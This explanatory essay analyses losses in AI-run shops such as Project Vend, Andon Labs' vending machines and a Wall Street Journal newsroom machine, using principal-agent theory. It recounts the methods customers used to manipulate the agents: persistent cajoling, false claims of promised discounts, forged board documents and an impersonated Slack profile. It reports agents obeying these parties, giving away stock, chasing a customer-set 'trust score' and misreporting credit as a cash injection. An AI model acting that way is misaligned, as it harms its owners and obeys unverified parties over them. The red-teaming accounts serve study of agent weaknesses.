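# What AI-run shops such as Project Vend show about losses from incompetent agents

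## The experiments and the two kinds of loss

In the Project Vend experiment, the AI company Anthropic let one of its language models run a small shop in its San Francisco office. A language model is a program that produces text. People in the field call it an agent when it can act on someone's behalf through software tools, which let its text start a web search, send a message or change a price. Anthropic ran the experiment with Andon Labs, a company that evaluates AI systems for safety. Andon Labs had already put models in charge of a simulated vending machine, and in 2026 it opened a store in San Francisco and a café in Stockholm with AI managers.

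The agents did much of the ordinary work of a shop, such as finding suppliers, ordering stock and answering customers. They also lost money by pricing goods below cost, giving stock away and inventing payment details. Economics has a well-developed account of why owners lose money through the people they hire, which rests mostly on the idea that a hired manager puts his own interests first. It is much less clear whether this account fits a language model, because an agent that gives a customer a free tungsten cube hurts its owner with no obvious gain to itself.

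### A fridge, some baskets and an iPad

According to *Project Vend*, Anthropic's own account, the first phase lasted about a month in the spring of 2025. The shop was a small refrigerator with some stackable baskets on top and an iPad for self-checkout. Claude Sonnet 3.7, one of Anthropic's models, ran the shop, and the staff called it Claudius to distinguish it from more normal uses of Claude.

Anthropic used a system prompt, a set of standing instructions, to tell Claudius that it owned a vending machine, that its task was to make a profit by stocking popular products from wholesalers, and that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below $0. The machine held about ten products per slot and the storeroom about thirty of each product, and Claudius was told not to order far more than that. It was also given a name, an email address and an opening balance. Anthropic told Claudius that it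 could sell more than the usual office snacks and drinks, and some of its worst trades were in metal cubes.

Claudius decided what to stock, what to charge, when to reorder or drop a product, and how to answer people. It had tools to search the web for products and suppliers, change prices on the checkout system, and talk to its customers over the workplace messaging service Slack. The customers were Anthropic employees, who used Slack to ask for goods and report delays. Claudius also had a tool for keeping notes. The shop's full history would have overflowed its context window, the limited amount of text a model can take into account at one time, so it had to write down things like the current balance and projected cash flow and look them up later.

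Claudius's email tool could not send real messages. When Claudius wrote to a wholesaler, Andon Labs, which co-organised the experiment, played the wholesaler, and nobody made this apparent to the model. Andon Labs employees also came to the office occasionally to restock the fridge. Under its prompt, Claudius could ask them questions for free but had to pay an hourly fee for physical labour. Anthropic concedes that parts of the arrangement were "somewhat deceptive", and gives the example that Claudius was talking to people through Slack although its instructions referred to email.

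The shop did not make money, and Anthropic concluded that it would not hire Claudius for the job. But Anthropic also said that its employees were not typical customers, and that they tried to get Claudius to misbehave as soon as they could chat with it. In *Project Vend*, a short blog commentary with the same title as Anthropic's report, Willison wrote that his first thought on reading about the set-up was whether the staff could resist tricking the machine. The month was therefore partly a test of shopkeeping and partly informal red teaming, which means trying to make a system fail to find its weaknesses. Ordinary customers at a corner shop would have put less of this pressure on the agent.

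### From a simulation to a shop on the street

The office shop grew out of a simulation. In *Vending-Bench*, Backlund and Petersson (2025) had nine language models run a vending machine over long periods of simulated time. They founded Andon Labs, and Anthropic describes Project Vend as the logical next step from their benchmark, because a model's economic usefulness depends on whether it can work for days or weeks without human help, and a vending business is a fairly simple way to test this.

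After the first phase, the partners rebuilt the office shop around several agents, including an AI chief executive, and extended it to Anthropic's offices in New York and London, according to Observer's profile of the founders. They also placed a machine in the Wall Street Journal's newsroom, where journalists persuaded the agent running it to give away snacks and a PlayStation 5, Il Sole 24 Ore reported. Andon Labs then opened its San Francisco store in April 2026, and the Stockholm café opened in the middle of that month, according to Daily Sabah's *Meet Mona* (2026). The San Francisco agent was still in charge in August, when *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reported that it had dismissed an employee for the first time.

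| Date | Experiment | Model | Setting | Who could talk to the agent | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Vending-Bench | Nine models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o3-mini | Simulated vending machine | Simulated suppliers, by email; a formula stood in for the customers | Backlund and Petersson |
| Spring 2025 | Project Vend, phase one | Claude Sonnet 3.7 ("Claudius") | Anthropic's San Francisco office | Anthropic employees, on Slack; Andon Labs staff | Anthropic |
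| Later in 2025 | Project Vend, phase two | Claude, as shopkeeper ("Claudius"), with a chief executive ("Seymour Cash") and a merchandise designer ("Clothius") | Anthropic's offices in San Francisco, New York and London | Anthropic employees | Observer |
| Late 2025 | Newsroom machine | Claude | Wall Street Journal newsroom | The newspaper's journalists | Il Sole 24 Ore |
| From April 2026 | Andon Market | Claude Sonnet 4.6 ("Luna") | Rented store in San Francisco | Job applicants, contractors and two employees | Observer |
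| From mid-April 2026 | Andon Café | Google's Gemini ("Mona") | Café in Stockholm | Baristas, on Slack; members of the public, by email; Andon Labs staff, by telephone | Observer, Daily Sabah, Associated Press |

It matters who could talk to the agent. In Vending-Bench, no customer could. Backlund and Petersson computed each day's sales from the price, the range of goods, the calendar and the weather, with random noise, so no customer could talk the agent into a discount, and any losses came from the model's own conduct or its dealings with suppliers. In the offices, customers could argue, plead and lie. A model that does well in the simulation and badly in an office may not have become a worse shopkeeper, since it faces a kind of pressure that the simulation left out. The model, the tools and the location also changed from one experiment to the next, usually together, so we can't safely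 attribute a difference between two rows of the table to any one of them.

### What an owner loses through an agent

When a shop owner puts someone else in charge of the shop, the owner is the principal and the person in charge is the agent. *Theory of the Firm* (Jensen and Meckling, 1976), a founding text of the economics of this relationship, defines it as a contract under which the principal engages the agent to perform some service on the principal's behalf and delegates some authority to make decisions. Claudius signed no contract, but it was given authority to make decisions for the shop.

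Jensen and Meckling assumed that both parties maximise their own utility, which gives good reason to expect that the agent will not always act in the principal's best interests. Their main example was a manager who owns only part of the firm and will choose activities that leave it worth less than if he were the sole owner. This leads to three costs. The principal spends money on monitoring, which in their usage covers budget restrictions, pay policies and operating rules as well as watching what the agent does. The agent may spend resources on bonding, which means guaranteeing that it will not harm the principal or will pay compensation if it does. Neither kind of spending achieves perfect obedience, so a gap remains between the agent's decisions and those that would have served the principal best. The money value of that gap is the residual loss. Agency costs are the sum of all three.

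Some of this applies to Project Vend. The cap on order sizes in Claudius's prompt is an operating rule, and so counts as monitoring. Bonding has no obvious counterpart, because the model had nothing of its own to pledge. The shop experiments show the residual loss. From here on, "agency loss" will mean something close to that, the gap between what the principal gets and what a competent, loyal agent would have delivered.

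The definition of residual loss doesn't depend on motive. A shopkeeper who misreads a price list departs from the owner's best decision, as does one who pockets the takings. But Jensen and Meckling's explanation of the loss relies on self-interest. In their theory, a manager who owns the whole firm has no reason to shortchange it, since every dollar he wastes is his own. Anthropic told Claudius that it owned the machine, so a model that took its instructions at face value would have had no conflict of interest with the shop, and any losses would have come from error. This argument is only theoretical, because calling a model an owner does not make it care about money, and its training may have left it with other aims.

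In *The principal's other problems* (2002), the management scholar John Hendry extended agency theory to agents who are "honest and dutiful", and he called the resulting difficulty honest incompetence. Kostova, Nell and Hoenen (2018) set out his reasoning in *Understanding Agency Problems in Headquarters-Subsidiary Relationships in Multinational Corporations*. Hendry held that an agency problem arises when the principal delegates decisions and cannot observe the agent, even if the agent is not self-interested. The trouble can start with principals who fail to state their objectives clearly, or with agents who have "limited competence to interpret objectives, judge situations, and take appropriate actions".

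Both halves of this fit Project Vend rather well. Anthropic asked for profits, but the part of the prompt it published gave no rule on discounts, and it has since speculated that Claude's training as a helpful assistant made the model far too willing to agree to customers' requests. Unusually, Anthropic both wrote the shopkeeper's instructions and trained the model, so an unclear objective could have entered at either stage.

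Hendry found that, with one exception, honest agents lead to essentially the same predictions as self-seeking ones. He concluded that effects commonly attributed to self-seeking may come from the agency relationship itself. This is his most awkward result for anyone who studies these shops, because if both kinds of agent produce much the same losses, the owner cannot tell from a loss which kind he has. A string of foolish-looking trades therefore does not by itself prove that the agent is honest.

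Other economists and management researchers have made the same distinction between motive and ability. Garicano and Rayo (2015), in *Why organizations fail*, sorted organisational failures into incentive problems, where agents do not want to act in the organisation's interests, and bounded rationality problems, where agents lack the information to do so. Kostova and colleagues combined the two, so that an agent may be both self-interested and error-prone. They expected different combinations to produce opportunistic, erroneous, unpredictable or dutiful behaviour.

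Some evidence from human agents also indicates that the distinction matters in practice. In *Opportunism and Honest Incompetence*, Kauppi and van Raaij (2015) studied government employees who bought goods outside the agreements negotiated by their central purchasing offices. Training and guidance reduced these purchases, but monitoring outputs did not. This is roughly what one would expect if many of the employees were confused about the rules, though the study also found a link to conflicting goals, so incompetence does not fully explain the purchases. Kauppi and van Raaij add that an agency problem can arise because the principal knows something the agent does not. Claudius was in that position, since it did not know who its wholesaler was.

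### The decomposition

The two kinds of loss can be written as parts of one sum. Let V* be what a competent, loyal agent would have earned from the shop. Let Vc be what a loyal agent with this agent's actual ability would have earned, and let V be what the shop did earn. Then

V* − V = (V* − Vc) + (Vc − V)

The left side is the agency loss. On the right, V* − Vc is the incompetence loss, which comes from error, ignorance and unreliability in an agent that is trying to serve its principal. Vc − V is the self-interest loss, the further loss when the agent pursues its own ends at the principal's expense.

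Suppose that in some week a competent, loyal agent would have earned $100, a loyal agent of this one's ability would have earned $40, and the shop in fact earned $30. The agency loss is $70, of which $60 is incompetence and $10 is self-interest. This split depends on which loss we measure first. If a fully competent agent with the same disloyal aims would have earned $50, then measuring disloyalty first attributes $50 of the same $70 loss to disloyalty and only $20 to incompetence. The formula above measures disloyalty at the agent's actual level of ability, which seems right for an owner who wants to know what this agent cost him. By this measure, a clumsy agent with bad aims may show a small self-interest loss because it bungles its own schemes as well as the owner's business. If an abler model had the same aims, the self-interest loss could grow even while the total shrank.

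The owner observes only V. He can roughly estimate V* by asking what a sensible person would have earned in the same shop, and Backlund and Petersson had one person play their simulation for comparison. He can't estimate Vc this way, because that would take a second copy of the agent, equally able and certain to be loyal, which nobody can supply. Any division of a shop's losses into incompetence and self-interest is therefore an inference from other evidence, such as the agent's messages and notes, who gained from the trade, and whether clearer rules stopped the loss.

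When a customer badgers an agent into selling below cost, the loss could be of either kind, and the accounts would look the same. If the agent did not realise that the sale lost money, and would have refused had it known, the loss is due to incompetence. If it did realise, and put the customer's pleasure ahead of the owner's profit, the loss is due to self-interest in the broad sense that covers any end but the owner's, even though the agent took nothing for itself.

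V also has to be measured for a particular owner, and the owners in these experiments are slightly unusual. Claudius's customers worked for Anthropic, so a discount moved value from the company's shop to its staff. Observer reported that Andon Labs's founders run their San Francisco store to learn what the agent can and cannot handle, rather than to earn retail margins. Fortune (2026) noted that the store's two workers are formally employees of Andon Labs with guaranteed pay, so the agent's mistakes don't affect their wages. It is simplest to let V stand for the shop's own accounts, though an experimenter may be content with a loss that would ruin a grocer.

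### Realised, averted and forgone losses

Reports on these shops tend to mix very different kinds of loss. A realised loss is money that is actually gone. Anthropic reported that Claudius's net worth fell most steeply when it bought a lot of metal cubes that it was then going to sell for less than it had paid.

A forgone loss is profit that the agent could have made but did not. One customer offered Claudius $100 for a six-pack of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink that sells online in the United States for $15. Claudius replied only that it would keep the request in mind. The shop missed $85 of profit, before delivery and labour costs, and its accounts would not show the loss. Forgone losses still count towards the agency loss, because V* includes the sales that a competent agent would have made. They are also the easiest losses to overstate, since one can always imagine a more competent agent.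 It is safer to count only opportunities that someone presented to the agent, as this customer did.

An averted loss is one the agent had committed the owner to before someone stepped in. Mona, the agent at the Stockholm café, ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen that had no stove. It then suggested that the staff cook them in a high-speed oven, until people pointed out that the eggs would explode. Any wasted eggs were a realised loss. The prevented damage to the oven was an averted loss and did not change V.

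V can therefore make the agent look more competent than it is. It reflects the work of both the agent and its minders, so whenever a person catches a mistake, the accounts look better than the agent's own decisions would have made them. The minders' time is also a monitoring cost in Jensen and Meckling's sense. Claudius's prompt let it question Andon Labs' staff for free, so some of that time was never charged to the shop.

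## Selling below cost and missing profitable sales

Employees placed special orders by messaging Claudius on Slack to ask for items that weren't in the shop's fridge. To set a price that covered its costs, Claudius first had to find a supplier and work out the cost with delivery. Instead, it often quoted a price first and discovered the cost when it placed the order, if it compared the two figures at all. Six months later, Anthropic described the agent as "blurting out a low price", along with an overly optimistic delivery time.

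Any shopkeeper sometimes quotes a price before he knows the cost. This does little harm if he checks the cost before he buys, because he can still ask the customer for more or turn the order down. Claudius lost money when it also bought the goods without checking, and its largest loss of this kind was on metal cubes.

### The tungsten cubes

Lewis-Kraus's New Yorker article *What Is Claude?* traces the demand for tungsten cubes to an engineer who asked for a one-inch cube of the metal. Other employees took up the joke, and Claudius began to treat "specialty metal items" as a line of business. According to TIME, it ordered around 40 tungsten cubes and sold most of them at a loss. Anthropic explained that Claudius had offered prices without doing any research, so potentially high-margin goods sold for less than they cost.

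Selling one tungsten cube too cheaply loses a few dollars, but Claudius also bought the cubes in bulk. The cap on order sizes in its instructions did not prevent this, because forty cubes just about fit in one slot and the storeroom. A limit on units works well enough when everything in the shop costs about as much as a soft drink, but it offers little protection when the agent buys items as expensive as tungsten cubes.

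Andon Labs's founders have seen other agents commit too much money to one purchase. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Autonomous Organizations*, a podcast interview from August 2025, Petersson recalled an agent that tried to buy five items at about $500 each when it had roughly $1,600. The payment failed, so the agent bought three and kept about $100. Backlund said that the models didn't seem to understand saving money for later. Neither was talking about the cubes, but this habit would make any pricing error worse, because a shop that has put most of its cash into one product has little left to restock the others.

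TIME reported that the shop's net worth fell from $1,000 to just under $800 over the month. Lewis-Kraus wrote that an inadvertent "fire sale" of cubes cut it by 17% on a single day in April. If the shop was still worth close to $1,000 that morning, it lost about $170 that day, most of its loss for the month. Anthropic tied the steepest fall to the purchase of the cubes. These may well be descriptions of the same event, but Lewis-Kraus dates the loss from the sale and Anthropic dates it from the purchase. If the shop values unsold cubes at what it paid for them, the loss appears when a customer buys one. If it values them at what customers will pay, the loss appears as soon as the cubes arrive.

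### What one cheap cube costs the owner

Suppose, for illustration, that Claudius buys a cube for $80 and sells it for $60 to an employee who would have paid up to $110. The owner loses $20 in cash. A competent agent that knew what the employee would pay could have charged $110, so the owner also misses a $30 profit. The agency loss is therefore $50. The employee gains the same $50, because she paid $60 for something worth $110 to her.

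The same calculation works for any price. If the cost is c, the buyer's valuation is v and the price is p, the owner makes p − c and the buyer gains v − p. Together they gain v − c, which is $30 here whatever Claudius charges, because the price only divides the gain between them. At $60 the employee gains $50, which is the entire $30 plus the $20 the owner loses.

The $20 is more certain than the $30, because no shopkeeper knows exactly what each customer would pay. If a competent shopkeeper would have charged $95, the agency loss is only $35. The example probably also overstates the real prices. Forty cubes at $80 would have cost $3,200, more than three times what the shop was worth, so Claudius presumably bought cheaper ones or collected some of the money from customers in advance.

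Suppose a second employee wants a cube only because everyone else has one, and would pay at most $65. At $60 the owner still loses $20, but this buyer gains only $5. The other $15 is wasted, because the shop spent $80 on something the buyer values at $65. A competent agent would not have bought him a cube, so the owner forgoes no margin and the agency loss is $20. Some of the real orders were probably like this, since the demand came from an office joke, though the cubes did find some use as paperweights.

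Where the mistake lay also depends on whether Claudius had already bought the cube when it quoted $60. If it had, the $80 was already spent, and $60 may have been the best offer left. The mistake was then the purchase, and refusing to sell would only have made the loss worse. If Claudius had not yet ordered the cube, it could still have avoided the whole loss. One employee suggested that it rely on pre-orders for unusual goods, and Claudius announced a "Custom Concierge" service to take them. Pre-orders are sensible because they keep a shop from buying things nobody wants, but the shop can still lose money on them if it sets its price before it knows its cost.

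Guessing prices can lose a shop money even when the guesses are right on average. If a cube costs $80 and the agent, without checking, quotes $60 half of the time and $100 the other half, employees who can buy the same cube online for $90 will ignore the high quotes and accept the low ones. Every sale then loses $20, although the average quote equals the cost. Lewis-Kraus reported price swings in the metal trade, which let customers buy on days when prices were low. According to Anthropic, employees in the second phase of the project tried to buy gold bars from the shop for less than the market price, so at least some of them knew how to take advantage of low prices.

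In Project Vend's second phase, the merchandise agent, Clothius, made a profit on some types of tungsten cube, though not all. This became much easier after Andon Labs bought a laser etching machine and could put logos on the cubes in-house. Since the cube craze could be profitable, at least with better equipment, it is fair to count part of the missing margin as forgone profit.

### Sales and price rises the shop missed

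The $85 that Claudius passed up on the Irn-Bru equaled about two-fifths of what the shop lost over the month. Claudius had almost everything it needed to accept the offer. The customer had named a price, and a web search would have turned up the cost. Claudius was also good at finding unusual drinks. When someone asked for Chocomel, a Dutch brand of chocolate milk, it quickly found two suppliers of Dutch products. The customer who wanted Irn-Bru may have been joking, but Claudius could have asked him to pay in advance.

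Nobody gained from this failure, unlike the sale of the cheap cubes. The shop missed a profit and the customer went without his drink. Claude's training as a helpful assistant might explain the low price of a cube, but not this case, since an agent that cared only about pleasing people would have bought the Irn-Bru. Perhaps the model took the message as a remark that needed a polite answer rather than as an order. That is a guess from one short reply, but on any reading it is hard to find a rival interest that Claudius was serving.

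The Coke Zero mistake was smaller. Claudius sold cans for $3.00 next to an employee fridge that held the same drink for free. A customer pointed this out, but Claudius changed nothing. It missed the profit from whatever else could have sold in that space, which was probably not much. Still, a competent shopkeeper would have replaced the Coke Zero with something the free fridge lacked, and customers often asked for such things.

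Claudius did once raise a price because of high demand, increasing Sumo Citrus, a variety of mandarin, by 18%, from $2.50 to $2.95. The extra money is trivial, but the increase shows that Claudius could notice when a product was selling well and change its price. Anthropic reported that Claudius also tracked its stock and reordered when products ran low. Products that keep running low can often be sold at a higher price, so Claudius regularly had evidence that it could charge more, but it nearly always restocked without raising the price.

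I would be wrong to count every one of those steady prices as a mistake.

 Many human shopkeepers hold prices steady for popular goods, because regular customers resent increases.

Better models still miss out on profit when setting prices. In *AutoVend* (2026), a simulation of vending operations, GPT-6.1 Sol was the most profitable language model but also had the largest pricing shortfall, at 30.18 yuan per machine per day, compared with 1.32 to 4.22 yuan for the others.

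### Missing information and poor judgment

In the second phase, Anthropic changed the inventory system so that Claudius could always see what it had paid for an item, which implies that it could not always do so before. This was a handicap when pricing goods already in stock. If Claudius bought cubes on Monday and priced them on Thursday, the purchase might have dropped out of its context window by then. It could have written the cost in its notes, but if it had to remember to do this for every purchase, it would have missed some.

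A record of past purchases does not help with a special order, because the shop has not yet bought the item. Claudius needed the supplier's price and could have searched for it before answering, but did not. That is closer to poor judgment, although clumsy search tools may have contributed, and Anthropic thought better ones would help.

Better research did not always lead to careful pricing. During the second phase, an engineer asked to lock in a price for a large order of onions to be delivered in January. Seymour Cash, the AI chief executive, had found one supplier charging $0.50 to $0.80 a pound and another that gave prices only on request. It proposed $0.65, the middle of the range, for 400 pounds, and planned to get exact quotes afterwards. Under its terms the shop would pay the difference if onions cost more, so a January price of $0.80 would have meant a $60 loss. Another employee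 then pointed out that American law bans onion futures, and Seymour Cash cancelled the plan.

The Coke Zero looks like the clearest case of bad judgment, since a customer had told Claudius that the drink was free in the other fridge. Claudius could not see that fridge, though, and its customers told it many false things. A shop that cut its prices whenever a customer called them foolish would soon fail. But Claudius could have checked the claim by asking Andon Labs's staff. It may also have accepted the point and later lost track of it, as Anthropic named learning and memory among the main difficulties of the first phase.

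A later pricing mistake is harder to excuse. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025), which covers seven office vending machines, describes an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4 that held a "Happy Hour" at which everything cost $1, including special orders. When a customer asked for a Tesla Cybertruck, the agent added one to his bill for $1, though it didn't need an inventory record to know that a truck costs more. After someone asked whether the promotion was financially viable, the agent calculated that it had promised goods costing about $493,345 in return for $40, and it asked Andon Labs for guidance. It eventually cancelled the orders, avoiding almost all of the loss.

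The agent could evidently do the calculation, but didn't until someone asked. Andon Labs found more generally that reminding an agent of its profit goal and telling it to consider whether its plans were feasible helped keep it on track. Such reminders contain no new facts about costs, so where they work, the agent either already knew enough or could have found out.

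## Discounts, giveaways and false claims of authority

Claudius set many bad prices on its own, and customers also talked it out of reasonable ones. Some kept asking for a better deal. Others made false claims, for example that Claudius had already promised them a discount or that they spoke for its owners.

### Discount codes in the office shop

According to Anthropic, employees cajoled Claudius over Slack into issuing numerous discount codes during the first phase. Many other people then used these discounts to lower prices Claudius had already quoted them. The agent also gave away some items, from a bag of chips to a tungsten cube.

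The price cuts after a quote are particularly hard to defend. A discount code can pay for itself if it attracts enough people who would otherwise not buy. But when a customer is ready to pay the quoted price, cutting it loses revenue without selling anything extra. Some of the employees may still have been undecided, and a discount could have saved those sales.

Learning Library's *When AI Runs a Vending Business*, a transcript of Anthropic's video about the project, includes an employee's account of one discount code. The employee claimed to be Anthropic's "preeminent legal influencer" and persuaded Claudius to create a 10% discount code for followers. When somebody made an expensive purchase and mentioned the code, Claudius gave the supposed influencer a free tungsten cube. Other employees then claimed to be influencers too, or found other ways to get coupons. The employee thought that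 Claudius "went into the red after this". This presumably means only that the shop began to lose money, since it still had most of its net worth at the end of the month.

Lewis-Kraus said in a Texas Public Radio interview, *Do the people building the AI chatbot Claude understand what they've created?* (2026), that employees invented discount codes and claimed that Anthropic had given them out. An ordinary checkout system would reject any code that wasn't on its list of valid ones, but Claudius seems to have relied on what customers told it.

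Claudius also offered a 25% discount to Anthropic employees. An employee pointed out to Claudius that "99% of your customers are Anthropic employees", so the discount lowered prices for almost every customer.

If an item costs the shop c and Claudius adds a markup m, the listed price is c(1 + m), and an employee with the 25% discount pays 0.75c(1 + m). This covers the cost only if m is at least 1/3, so any markup under 33.3% loses money on every discounted sale. For example, an employee pays $3.75 for an item that costs $4 and lists at $5, and the shop loses 25 cents. For any discount d, the break-even markup is d/(1 − d), so the influencer's 10% code required a markup of only 11.1%.

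At higher markups, the shop still makes a profit after the discount, but a much smaller one. With a 50% markup, the $4 item lists at $6 and an employee pays $4.50. The profit falls from $2 to 50 cents, so the shop has to sell four times as many to earn the same amount. Lower prices probably brought in some extra sales, but one office is unlikely to have bought four times as many snacks. Claudius could have made the discount harmless by first raising every listed price by a third, so that employees still paid the old prices. Anthropic's account of the month doesn't describe such an increase or give the markups on ordinary stock, so we can't tell how many of the discounted sales were below cost.

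Claudius began its reply to the employee with "You make an excellent point!" After further discussion, it announced a plan to simplify its prices and eliminate discount codes, but it was offering the codes again within days.

The AI shopkeeper may have forgotten the plan, perhaps because it did not write it down or check its notes, or it may have remembered the plan and given way anyway. Better notes would help a forgetful shopkeeper but would do little for one that knows the rule and cannot refuse a customer.

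### Happy Hour

The most extreme bargains came during the $1 Happy Hour at one of the seven office machines that Andon Labs described in August 2025. By the end of that month, more than 500 people had used the machines, which had taken in over $14,000 in sales. At each site, customers usually tried to trick the agent several times a day. None of the agents had made a meaningful profit, even though Andon Labs regularly stepped in to help.

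During the Happy Hour, a customer whom Andon Labs calls Mark found nothing he wanted in stock and asked whether he could buy credit for later. The agent offered him $50 of credit for $1. Perhaps it treated credit as another $1 item, but the shop would have had to supply $50 worth of goods later. Andon Labs compared the offer to a loan with abysmal interest.

A second customer, Ben, then asked for 1,000 of these $50 credits for $1,000. The agent first took him to mean $1,000 of credit for $1,000, which would have cost the shop nothing. Ben told it to do the maths correctly, and it agreed that he should have $50,000. His multiplication was right, but the agent never questioned the mistake in the offer, which was to sell $50 of credit for $1.

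The agent then charged Ben for the credit by deducting the $1,000 bill from his new balance. It also deducted $13 for his other Happy Hour orders, which left him with $48,987. By this accounting, he had paid no cash. Andon Labs put the direct loss at $49,000, about three and a half times the seven machines' total sales.

A customer had also asked the agent to include a trust score and a business score in every message, and it gave Ben ten out of ten for both. Andon Labs thought the agent seemed far more focused on these scores than on profits. The customer had in effect given it a second target, and the easiest way to improve the scores was to agree with people. Even when the agent wrote to Andon Labs to report a financial emergency, it listed the high trust ratings first among its results. It then listed Ben's $1,000, which it described as a major injection of cash, although it had let him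 pay with credit.

Employees had a similar influence over Claudius at Anthropic's own offices. Anthropic reported that, in the second phase, employees convinced it to end all its messages with a particular emoji or sign-off. This cost the shop nothing, but it is worrying that a customer could give the shopkeeper a lasting instruction just by asking.

A customer called Adam owed $10 for a bundle of goods, $3 for three tungsten cubes and $1 for the Cybertruck, $14 in total.

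The shop's account held about $1,001, so it could never have bought a truck, and the agent averted most of the losses on the orders by cancelling them. Andon Labs does not record what happened to Ben's credit. It may have remained a claim on the shop, but the shop could have honoured at most a small part of it. The agent valued the goods it had promised at $493,345, which indicates how badly it judged its promises but is a poor measure of what they cost. A firm with more money, or with customers who held it to its word, would have found it harder to back out.

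### Customers who lied

Mark, Ben and Adam asked openly for absurdly good terms. A customer who lies poses a different problem, because the agent's decision might be reasonable if his claim were true. For example, a shop should honour a discount it has promised, and a shopkeeper should usually obey the owner.

According to CBS News' *Why Anthropic's AI Claude tried to contact the FBI in a test*, one of Anthropic's staff tricked Claudius out of $200 by saying it had previously committed to a discount. This is about as much as the shop lost in its entire first month, though CBS News doesn't say when the trick took place. The lie is effective against a language model like Claudius, which could see only part of its own history and so couldn't be sure that it had never made a promise it couldn't find. The claim was also quite plausible because Claudius had issued discount codes to almost anyone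 who asked. A careful shopkeeper would have asked to see the message, which an honest customer could have shown fairly easily because these conversations took place on Slack.

The same weakness appeared at one of the other office machines. A customer pretended to have a $1 million budget and asked the agent to find new algorithms for processing language. The agent drafted an email to the computer science laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that presented the vending business as a services company and asked about licensing terms. Andon Labs reported that a human reviewer stopped the email. Sending it would have cost little, because it only asked for a consultation. But the agent had believed that someone with $1 million to spend on research would spend it through a vending machine, and it had not asked for any evidence of the money.

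Other lies concerned who was in charge. In the second phase, Anthropic held a vote on a name for the AI chief executive, and an employee named Mihir suggested "Big Dawg". A colleague claimed, without evidence, that their entire part of the organisation had voted for this name, and Claudius believed it. The colleague then proposed changing the name to "Big Mihir", and Claudius announced that Mihir himself had won election as chief executive. The people overseeing the project had to take control back and give it to Seymour Cash, the agent they had already chosen for the job.

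Anthropic reports no financial loss from this incident. Claudius accepted an unsupported claim about how people had voted. It also confused choosing a name with choosing a person, though nobody seems to have lied to it about that. An agent that is confused about who its boss is can do a great deal of damage without being deceived. One of Andon Labs' agents created a board of directors on its own initiative and appointed a trusted customer as chairman.

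The simplest case of impersonation exploited the software that connected Andon Labs' agents to Slack, which showed them only a user's name. Some people noticed this, created a profile identical to an Andon Labs employee's, and persuaded the agent to resell Apple MacBooks for $5 each. Andon Labs still required a person to approve the final step of any purchase, so the agent did not place an order and this loss was also averted.

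Andon Labs classed the MacBook incident as a failure of scaffolding, the tools and procedures around the model. This seems right about the confusion over identity, but not about the price. If two users look exactly alike to the agent, it cannot tell which is the real employee, however good its judgment. It needs to see an account number or some other unique identifier. But a shopkeeper told to sell laptops for $5 ought to ask whether he has understood correctly, even if the instruction really comes from the owner. The agent evidently did not object strongly enough to stop.

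A human manager can check who is giving him orders by face, by voice or with a phone call. Claudius knew both the owner and the customers only through text, sometimes in the same channel, and it did not know that its wholesaler was Andon Labs. An agent in this position can reasonably be unsure of what is real, but that uncertainty should have made it more cautious about spending money on a stranger's word.

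### The Wall Street Journal's newsroom

After many months, Anthropic's employees had begun to tire of tricking the shopkeeper, so the company let Wall Street Journal reporters test the set-ups from both phases in a place it did not control. *Incident 1313* in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm from AI systems, dates the installation to around mid-November 2025.

The test lasted three weeks, according to Wilkins in *Anthropic's Advanced New AI Tries to Run Vending Machine, Goes Bankrupt*. The agent started with $1,000 and instructions to make a profit by stocking popular products. Journalists could request goods on Slack. At first a person had to approve each purchase, but later the agent could place orders of up to $80 by itself.

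The agent was fairly firm at first, telling one journalist that it would not order a PlayStation 5 under any conditions. Its resistance weakened after the organisers opened the Slack channel to about 70 journalists. One of them, the investigative reporter Katherine Long, exchanged about 140 messages with the agent. PYMNTS's *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (2026) reports that she urged it to embrace its "communist roots". The agent then announced an "Ultra-Capitalist Free-For-All", two hours when everything in the machine would be free.

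Long had to be far more persistent than anyone normally would be for a free bag of crisps. But the event lowered the price for everyone in the newsroom, so one determined customer was enough to cost the shop a lot of money. Another staff member then convinced the agent that ever charging for goods was against the newspaper's policy, and prices dropped to zero again.

The agent also bought things other than snacks, including bottles of wine, a live betta fish and the PlayStation 5 it had earlier ruled out. The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI kiosk agent bought a PlayStation 5, ordered a live fish* reported that it bought the console for "marketing purposes". All of these goods arrived, and PYMNTS noted that the shop gave them away. The shop therefore took an actual loss on them, which it did not on the Cybertruck or the MacBooks.

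A PlayStation 5 costs several hundred dollars, well above the agent's $80 limit, so unless the organisers had raised the limit, a person must have approved the order. Human review stopped the cheap laptops and could presumably have stopped the console, but people testing an agent have good reason to let a silly purchase go through to see what happens. Some of the money was therefore closer to the cost of an experiment than to a loss an ordinary owner would have suffered.

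Slashdot's *Anthropic's AI Lost Hundreds of Dollars Running a Vending Machine* explains that Anthropic introduced a second version of the shop partway through, with Seymour Cash supervising the shopkeeper. Seymour Cash stopped the free promotion and waited for sales to pick up. Long came back with forged documents claiming that the board had suspended the chief executive's decision-making power and temporarily halted all for-profit sales. Both agents eventually accepted this, and everything became free again. Wilkins wrote that Seymour Cash resisted for a while, but The Decoder reported that neither agent questioned the document.

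Anthropic had added Seymour Cash partly to restrain the shopkeeper's generosity, which can work only while the shopkeeper has to listen to it. Long's forgery got around this supervisor because she only had to persuade it that someone more senior had already decided to give goods away, not that doing so was a good idea. Obeying would have been correct if the board really had stopped the shop from charging. But neither agent seems to have asked the people at Anthropic or Andon Labs whether there was any such decision, which would have been the natural thing to do before giving away the stock.

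Reports differ about how much the shop lost. Wilkins says the agent ended about $1,000 in debt, PYMNTS says it was more than $1,000 in the red, and The Decoder reports losses of more than $1,000. The headline of the Journal's article, which the AI Incident Database reproduces, puts the loss at "Hundreds of Dollars". The shop started with $1,000, so a loss of slightly more than that would have left it with almost nothing, while a debt of $1,000 would mean it had lost about $2,000. The smaller loss is closer to the headline's figure.

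Either amount is tiny for a newspaper, and 70 journalists who were trying to break a vending machine are not a fair sample of the public. The test is therefore better evidence of what determined people can make the agent do than of how much a normal shop would lose. It also shows that the problem was not limited to Anthropic's staff, who knew the model unusually well. Logan Graham, who leads Anthropic's red team, called the result "enormous progress".

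### Training to be helpful

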